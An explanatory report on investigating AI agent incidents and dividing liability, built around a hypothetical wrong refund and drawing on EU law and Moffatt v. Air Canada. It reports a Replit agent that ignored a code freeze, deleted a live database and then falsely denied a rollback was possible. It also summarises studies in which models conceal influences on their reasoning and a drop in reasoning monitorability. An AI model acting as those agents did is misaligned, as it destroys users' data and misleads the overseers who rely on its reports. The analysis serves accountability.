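7. **Write a test that fails before the repair and passes after it.** Someone other than the owner should run it, and run it again whenever the model, the tool or the policy changes.

For the refund, the result might look like this.

| Root cause | Owner | Repair | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
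| The old policy stayed searchable | Head of customer policy | Publishing a new policy withdraws the old one from the index | Publish a dummy policy in a test copy, then search for its predecessor |
| The validator relied on the same document as the agent | Engineer responsible for the validator | It reads the current refund window from the order system | Plant an outdated policy; the validator must reject a 45-day-old order |
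| The gate ignored the order's age | Head of customer policy | Add the date check to the refund rule | Send a $480 refund for a 45-day-old order; the gate must block it |
| Finance checked refunds only once a month | Head of payments | A weekly list of refunds made outside the window | Add a late refund to test data; it must appear on the next list |

The head of customer policy owns the gate's rule but can't change the gate's software, so the platform team has to install the date check. Any delay in installing it would be a separate problem with its own owner. If the retailer can make only one repair this week, it should add the date check, which blocks a late refund whether the mistake came from the index, the model or the validator.

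## Explaining why the agent acted

The retailer now knows what to repair, but people will still ask why the agent paid the $480. An engineer who asks this usually wants to know what to change. An auditor wants to know whether the payment broke a rule and who was responsible, and the customer mostly wants to know whether the decision stands. If the dispute reaches court, the judge may have to decide whether the retailer's conduct caused a loss.

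### Records, tests and the model's own statement

| Explanation | Question it can answer | In the refund case | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account from records | What happened, and did it break a rule? | Retrieval returned the old policy, and the agent then paid | Auditor, customer, court |
| A causal account from tests | What would have changed the outcome? | With the current policy, the agent refuses | Engineer, court |
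| The model's own statement | What reasons does the model give when asked? | "I should have verified the policy" | Engineer, as a lead to check |

Records can show that the agent received the 60-day policy before it paid, but not that the policy caused the payment. The agent might have paid anyway because the customer was insistent. Replaying the case with the current policy instead can test whether it would have.

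Investigators can find out what caused an agent's action without access to the model's inner workings. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted replies that the company called undesired. xAI then ran "multiple ablations and experiments" on Grok's instructions, removing or changing parts of them and comparing the results. The company blamed three passages in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". An engineer can delete that line and test the chatbot again.

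### The Replit agent's account of itself

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. He told the agent to freeze the code, but Fortune reports that it deleted the app's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked when its queries came back empty and violated an instruction to wait for approval. It also wrote, "I destroyed months of work in seconds." Investigators can check the commands against the command log and the instruction against the conversation. They cannot confirm the panic from a log, which records only the empty result and the command that followed. The claim of "months" is also doubtful, because Lemkin had worked with the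 agent for nine days, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, although the contacts may have taken longer to collect.

The agent also wrongly ruled out a rollback, as Lemkin found when he tried one. It told him that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* points out that rollbacks cover database changes, according to Replit's documentation, so checking the documentation would have been more useful than asking the agent.

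The false statement spread anyway. Analytics India Magazine reported that the deletion could not be reversed, citing the AI's "own logs" as confirmation. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* describes the data loss as permanent.

Lemkin's questions also shaped what the agent wrote. The Register reports that he asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale. According to Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model*, Lemkin also asked it for an apology letter to Replit's support team. Goedecke considers forcing a model to admit mistakes "a really bad idea". A model can produce a severity score or an apology on request without having measured the severity or regretted its actions.

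The reported confession also gives little help in deciding what to fix, because it describes the agent's bad conduct. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases would have protected the data however the agent behaved.

The "confession" at PocketOS has the same weakness. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the agent wrote, "I violated every principle I was given," and added that it had guessed instead of verifying. The first statement is too broad, since the git rule it cited did not cover the deletion. The second fits the sequence of events but leaves out the token's excessive powers and Railway's immediate deletion, both of which somebody could change. TechYes' *PocketOS maker says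 an AI agent "deleted our production database"* (2026) rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot itself.

### Why asking the agent produces a new text

A language model generates each reply from the text in its context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the software typically sends the model the conversation so far, followed by the question. The model then generates a plausible continuation, with no separate store of reasons to draw on. Most of what it can report about its actions comes from the messages, commands and results in that text, which an investigator can also read.

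The model's earlier reasoning may be missing from the text it receives when asked to explain an action. Anthropic's newer large models keep this reasoning by default, but older ones and all its small Haiku models drop it from earlier turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes discarding reasoning between turns. From GPT-5.6 on, developers can choose to include it, according to OpenRouter's *ReasoningContext*. In long conversations, software may also replace earlier messages with a summary. The PocketOS agent's model keeps earlier reasoning by default, so the agent's confession may have drawn on some of that reasoning if Cursor sent it back.

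The wording of the question also becomes part of the agent's context. "Why did you break the refund policy?" presupposes that the refund agent broke it, so the agent may apologise for failing to verify the refund window even though it correctly applied the only policy it had received.

An engineer who wants the agent's account should therefore ask a neutral question, such as "What led to this payment?" The engineer can then compare the answer with one from a different model given the same transcript. If the two explanations match, the agent's answer probably adds nothing to what the transcript already shows. The engineer can also ask the agent, in a separate copy of the conversation, why it broke a rule that it actually followed. If the agent admits to breaking that rule, its other admissions deserve little weight.

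### How often written reasoning reveals an influence

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation because the model wrote it before acting. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. They can't observe that directly, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

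Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. They kept the cases where the model switched to the suggested answer, and a second model judged whether the reasoning described the cue's influence. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related model without that training.

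How often models acknowledged a cue depended heavily on the cue. R1 acknowledged a black square beside the suggested answer only 25% of the time. When the user objected and asked "Are you sure?", almost no model acknowledged that the objection had changed its answer. This matters for a refund agent because customers often object to a refusal. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar spread, with models acknowledging correct hints more than 80% of the time when they were written as equations, but often less than 10% of the time when they were plain.

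Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on questions containing six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) uses the same questions and models, and reports that in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. The models may not have been concealing the hints, since the questions asked only for an answer. But a company that stores only what its agent tells customers discards the reasoning, which is better evidence of why the agent acted.

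*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a broader test by the safety group Redwood Research, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. It found that every model still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them relatively often but rarely mentioned them. For the newest models, Redwood could read only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of hints. The scores also depend on which model judges the reasoning. On the same transcripts, Claude 3 Opus rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as much less faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

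The reasoning of newer models may be even harder to monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's reasoning supports monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to evade monitoring. A refund agent would not normally have such instructions.

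Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment to questioning an agent after an incident, reported in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*. They asked three models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence rejecting an obvious candidate into the model's reasoning. The models included the expected item more than 99% of the time without the insertion and between 7% and 44% of the time with it, so the reasoning text clearly affected the answers.

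The researchers then asked why the item was missing. Some of the inserted sentences gave an absurd reason, such as hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, for example that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name.

| Model | Disclosed an absurd reason | Disclosed a plausible reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

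In the other cases, the models gave unrelated explanations, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. The inserted sentences are artificial, and companies now mostly use newer models. But Hao and colleagues knew what had changed each answer, so they could see that the models usually gave a different reason.

### When the reasoning is still good evidence

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that such gaps are systematic, and links them partly to how a model spreads its processing across many parts of the network. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a reasoning text can be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Allowing more computation raised the share of texts that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair defence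 of the reasoning as a partial account, but a partial account doesn't help an auditor if it omits the influence that led the agent to break the rule.

In its August 2025 study *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, METR gave models maths problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were so complicated that the models had to work through them in writing. Among 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the model may have neither shown the steps nor mentioned the clue.

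METR also had a model read the reasoning and judge, without seeing the clue, whether the answer came from the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that did not. These are excellent results, but at that rate a company that screened 10,000 runs that used no clue would still get 380 false alarms. METR used a special prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

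The agent's written reasoning is most useful when the task was too hard to do without writing out the steps, and when nobody trained or instructed the model to hide them. The investigator also needs the original text, which may be impossible to obtain because OpenAI shows developers only summaries and Anthropic returns the reasoning in encrypted blocks.

A model can easily compare 45 days with 60 without writing out the steps. If the refund agent wrote "45 days is within the 60-day window", that is good evidence that it had read the old policy, but a replay is still needed to show that the policy determined its decision. Reasoning that doesn't mention the customer's complaints is only weak evidence that they had no effect.

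### Two explanations of the refund

The customer needs a short explanation and a clear outcome. The right-hand column is for the retailer's own file.

| Sentence to the customer | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| We refunded $480 for your order. | Payment service's record |
| The order was 45 days old, and our refund window is 30 days. | Order system; current policy |
| Our automated assistant used an old policy that allowed 60 days. | Trace of the retrieval step; replay results |
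| This was our mistake, and you can keep the money. | Customer-service operations manager's signed decision |

The letter leaves out the validator and the gate because the customer can't do anything about them. If the agent had refused a valid refund, the letter would also have to include a way to reach a person who could reverse the decision.

The auditor needs the full sequence and the evidence for each part of it. The replay figures here are invented.

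| Sentence to the auditor | Record behind it |
|---|---|
| The agent paid $480 on a 45-day-old order, outside the 30-day window. | Payment service; order system; policy with its effective date |
| Retrieval had returned a superseded policy with a 60-day window. | Trace of step 3, with the document version; security's copy of the index |
| The validator approved the refund using the same policy. | Validator's entry, with its inputs |
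| The gate allowed it because the amount was under $500, so no person reviewed it. | Gate's entry, with the rule version; approval field |
| The agent paid in ten of ten replays with the old policy and in none of ten with the current one. | Replay report, with the model version and settings |
| The old policy was still searchable after the new one took effect. | History of the document index |

The auditor's version should also list what remains unknown:

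- **Whether the retrieval entry is accurate.** Only the platform team's software recorded that step. Repeating the search on security's copy of the index can support the entry but can't prove it.
- **Whether anything else influenced the model.** The replays show that the policy made the difference in this conversation, but not how the model weighed the customer's other remarks.
- **Why nobody withdrew the old policy.** The index's history shows that it stayed, but the reason has to come from the people involved.

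Neither explanation relies on the agent's own statement. If the auditor asks for such a statement, the retailer should label it as text generated after the event and include the exact question, the model version and the full context the model received.

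## How responsibility is divided between companies

The explanations of the $480 refund concern the retailer's own systems and staff, but other companies supplied the model, the agent's software and the payment service. If the retailer wants one of those companies to cover part of the loss, it has to show what that company controlled and promised.

### What each company can see and change

Suppose the retailer also hired an integrator, a consultancy that connects an agent to a company's systems. The last column describes common commercial practice, though contracts vary.

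| Company | What it can see | What it can change | What its contract usually disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests and replies, for as long as it keeps them | The model and its safety filters | That outputs are accurate or suit a particular purpose |
| Agent vendor | The steps of each run, if it hosts the harness | The harness, retrieval software, default instructions and logging | The model's mistakes; the customer's documents and settings |
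| Payment or cloud service | Every call that uses the retailer's key | What a key permits; delays and confirmations | Actions that someone takes with a valid key |
| Integrator | The configuration at handover | Connections and permissions during the project | Faults that appear after the customer accepts the work |
| Deployer (the retailer) | Orders, policies, complaints and any logs its suppliers share | Policies, limits, approvals and choice of suppliers | Less, because consumer law restricts what it can disclaim to customers |

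Business software suppliers also commonly cap their liability, often at the fees from the previous 12 months.

Perhaps none of these companies can find the cause of the refund alone. The model provider received the 60-day policy but couldn't know that the retailer had replaced it. The retailer knew the current policy but may never have seen the passage the model received.

The law also has to determine which company is responsible for each component. The EU's AI Act doesn't settle whether retrieval software is part of the model or the AI system, but *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) argues that it is part of the system. On that reading, the vendor and the retailer are responsible for the retrieval error, not the model provider.

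### What Moffatt v. Air Canada decided

The best-known ruling on a company's chatbot also concerned a refund. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It replied that travellers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

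In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages. It found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money.

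Air Canada denied liability for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or in a chatbot's reply, and that customers don't have to check one against the other.

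Air Canada also lost on two points because it didn't provide evidence. It relied on contract terms but didn't produce them, so the tribunal rejected that defence. It also gave no figure for the reduced fare, so the tribunal inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case, and accepted Moffatt's figure. A retailer that can't produce its logs and policies could lose a dispute for the same reason, even if its agent acted correctly.

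Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the tribunal's ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Hedley's criticism is fair because the tribunal spent one paragraph on the chatbot's legal status and had no information about how it worked.

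The ruling leaves much about agents undecided. Air Canada's chatbot gave wrong information but didn't pay anyone or delete anything, so the tribunal didn't consider whether a company can recover money that its software pays out by mistake, which the retailer would need to know about the $480. No supplier was a party to the case, so the tribunal didn't divide the loss between companies. Because liability depended on a lack of reasonable care, a company with good tests and a well-designed policy gate might have a defence that Air Canada did not.

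A US case, *Mobley v. Workday*, bears more directly on suppliers. Job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. In July 2024, a federal court in California let them pursue the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense, and in May 2025 it allowed applicants aged 40 and over to proceed as a group. The case shows that a supplier may have to defend a claim from people who never signed a contract with it. However, neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and the case concerns screening software rather than an AI agent that acts through tools.

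### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them. Since August 2, 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people, so the retailer's customers should be able to tell that they are dealing with AI.

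The duties that matter most after an incident apply only to high-risk systems. These are AI systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, and AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. A refund agent probably falls outside both, but it could come under Annex III if the retailer also let it assess customers' creditworthiness.

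| Duty | Who has it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Articles 12 and 19) | Provider | A system that records events automatically; at least six months' retention of logs the provider controls |
| Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26) | Provider and deployer | A design that lets people intervene; overseers with competence, training and authority |
| Use and monitoring (Article 26) | Deployer | Following the instructions, watching for risks, suspending use if one appears, and keeping logs it controls for at least six months |
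| Serious incidents (Articles 26 and 73) | Deployer tells the provider; provider reports to the authority | A report within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases |
| Explanation (Article 86) | Deployer | A clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules in the first three rows. For Annex III uses, the start date moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For Annex I products, it moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons.

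The duties in Articles 73 and 86 have no practical effect yet, even though both articles are outside the postponed chapter and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2, 2026, as the starting date for incident reports. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, explains that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. The final regulation postponed those rules too.

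Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Agent vendors often change models and tools, so some systems may lose the exemption quickly. Disputes are likely over whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

The European Commission's *Article 26* limits the deployer's retention duty to logs "under their control". A vendor that hosts the logs has to keep them, but these retention rules don't entitle the deployer to a copy. The six-month minimum for keeping logs rules out deleting them after 90 days, which would otherwise be reasonable for a refund agent's conversations.

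Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The $480 refund does not meet this definition. The reporting limit falls from 15 days to ten for a death, and to two for a widespread infringement or such a disruption of critical infrastructure. The time can run from when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, "where applicable", so a deployer that waits ten days to tell the provider might leave the provider only five days to report. The provider can send an incomplete report first.

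Under Article 73, the provider must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This preserves evidence, as does copying the document index before withdrawing the old policy. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gives practical examples of how the reporting rules work, but the final guidance had not appeared by July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

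The right to an explanation in the European Commission's *Article 86* covers only Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, and only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. AlgoSoc notes that the GDPR already gives people some rights to an explanation of automated decisions. If the agent wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer would therefore have to rely on the GDPR or consumer law.

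Article 25(4) is the most useful rule for dividing responsibility. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The agreement doesn't bind the deployer, who has to negotiate access separately.

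Regulators can obtain evidence that a customer can't. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies under its supervision to explain their systems, give access to them and retain data. The AI Office supervises many agents whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for most other systems and deployers, but several countries had not appointed theirs by July.

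*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. This list is worth making for a refund agent too, and a detailed tool allowlist already contains much of it.

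### Product liability for software

An injured person can also claim against a supplier they have no contract with. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The claimant must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

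The directive helps claimants who can't inspect how the product works. If they present enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to keep good records.

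But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes, and any data used for professional purposes. If an agent erased a customer's family photos, the customer could have a claim. The retailer's $480 loss is purely financial, and the PocketOS database held business data, so neither would qualify.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have added disclosure rules and a presumption of causation to fault-based claims. In February 2025, the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. National law still governs fault-based claims, so the same agent error may be easier to prove in one EU country than in another.

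### Voluntary guidance

Guidance from standards bodies and governments doesn't determine who pays, but a court may consult it when deciding what reasonable care required.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is the most practical one for a deployer. Under it, organisations should divide responsibilities among their own staff and with outside suppliers. The retailer can assign ownership internally using the split described earlier, but it has to set out the vendor's duties in a contract.

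In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. In their companion report on agents, they recommend that the orchestration layer's operator keep multi-agent records coherent. Hacker and Holweg also want oversight to shift toward that layer, because agents interact there. It makes sense to give the operator the duty to keep records, but that duty shouldn't make it bear the whole loss, since it can accurately record a bad document without the power to correct it. Bengio and colleagues spread responsibility across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and say that practices for multi-agent systems and supply chains are still being researched.

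Ojewale and colleagues note that the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for records that support oversight and investigation. In February 2026, NIST started an initiative on standards for agents, including standards for identity and authorisation. That work could make it easier to establish whose authority an agent used.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its relations with suppliers. Companies can be certified against it. A certificate is evidence that the vendor has a process for assigning responsibilities, but not that it can produce the record of a particular refund, so the retailer should ask for evidence of both.

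### Liability on the deployer or by control

Suppose the retailer buys its validator from an outside company for $1,000 a month. The contract caps that company's liability at 12 months' fees, or $12,000. The stale policy then causes the 212 wrong refunds from the earlier example, which cost $19,080.

One approach makes the deployer bear the loss unless a contract assigns it to another company. Suppose a retailer's agent causes a loss because another company's validator failed. The retailer chose to give the agent access to payments, set its limits and gained from the savings. Customers can complain to one company and don't have to find out whose component failed. But the retailer can't repair the validator, and its maker has little financial reason to do so, even though one repair could protect every retailer that uses it.

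The alternative divides the loss according to who could have prevented it. Under this approach, the result depends on the validator's job:

- If the contract asked it to check decisions against the document the agent had retrieved, it did its job. The retailer bears the full $19,080.
- If the contract required it to read the current refund window from the order system and it didn't, both companies could have prevented the loss. An equal split would cost each $9,540.

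The equal split is a judgment, since the formula for causal contribution doesn't determine the shares. Even if the validator's maker were wholly responsible, the cap would limit the retailer's recovery to $12,000, leaving it with a loss of $7,080.

Dividing liability by control gives better incentives for repair but requires much more evidence. If establishing a $9,540 share takes $10,000 worth of lawyers' and engineers' time, the retailer won't pursue it. Dividing liability this way can also reward a supplier for controlling less. For example, the validator's maker might turn down access to the order system so that nobody could expect it to know the current window.

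It is better to combine the two by having the retailer answer to its customers in full and without delay, then recover the cost from its suppliers according to what they controlled and promised. Customers wouldn't have to wait for the investigation, and suppliers would still have a reason to fix their products. This works only if the retailer can obtain the evidence cheaply, so it has to arrange access to it before anything goes wrong.

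### Contract terms that make an investigation possible

The periods below are examples, not legal standards.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | Deliver the full record of any run within two working days, including inputs, retrieved documents and tool calls | The retailer sees the payment but not the 60-day policy |
| Retention | Keep those records for at least six months | The supplier deletes them before finance notices the error |
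| Legal hold | Suspend deletion within 24 hours of a request | Evidence expires during the dispute |
| Incident notice | Report a fault that may affect the retailer within 48 hours | The agent keeps paying after the supplier knows of the fault |
| Change notice | Give 30 days' warning of a new model, tool description or retrieval setting | Nobody tests the change before it reaches customers |
| Version disclosure | Name the exact version of the model and software in every record | Engineers replay the failure on a different model |
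| Replay | Keep the old version available for 90 days after replacing it | Nobody can test the suspected cause |
| Subcontractors | Obtain the same terms from its own suppliers | The vendor says it never had the model provider's logs |

A supplier has to keep records long enough to cover problems that the retailer detects late. If it deletes them after 30 days, the relevant ones may be gone by the time the retailer completes its monthly reconciliation.

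Ojewale and colleagues recommend that the deployer also record how it obtained the model, for example through an online service or as a downloaded copy, and which licence restrictions applied. A supplier may later argue that the retailer used the model for a purpose the licence excluded.

Vendors may refuse to hand over full logs because the logs contain trade secrets or other customers' data. The contract can let an independent investigator read the sensitive parts and report only the findings. It should also require the vendor to separate each customer's records, so one dispute doesn't expose another company's customers.

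A small retailer has little chance of changing a large model provider's standard terms, but it can choose a vendor that exports complete traces, and it can run its own gateway to record what the model receives. Before signing, it should ask the vendor for the complete record of one test refund and check whether the record includes the document version.
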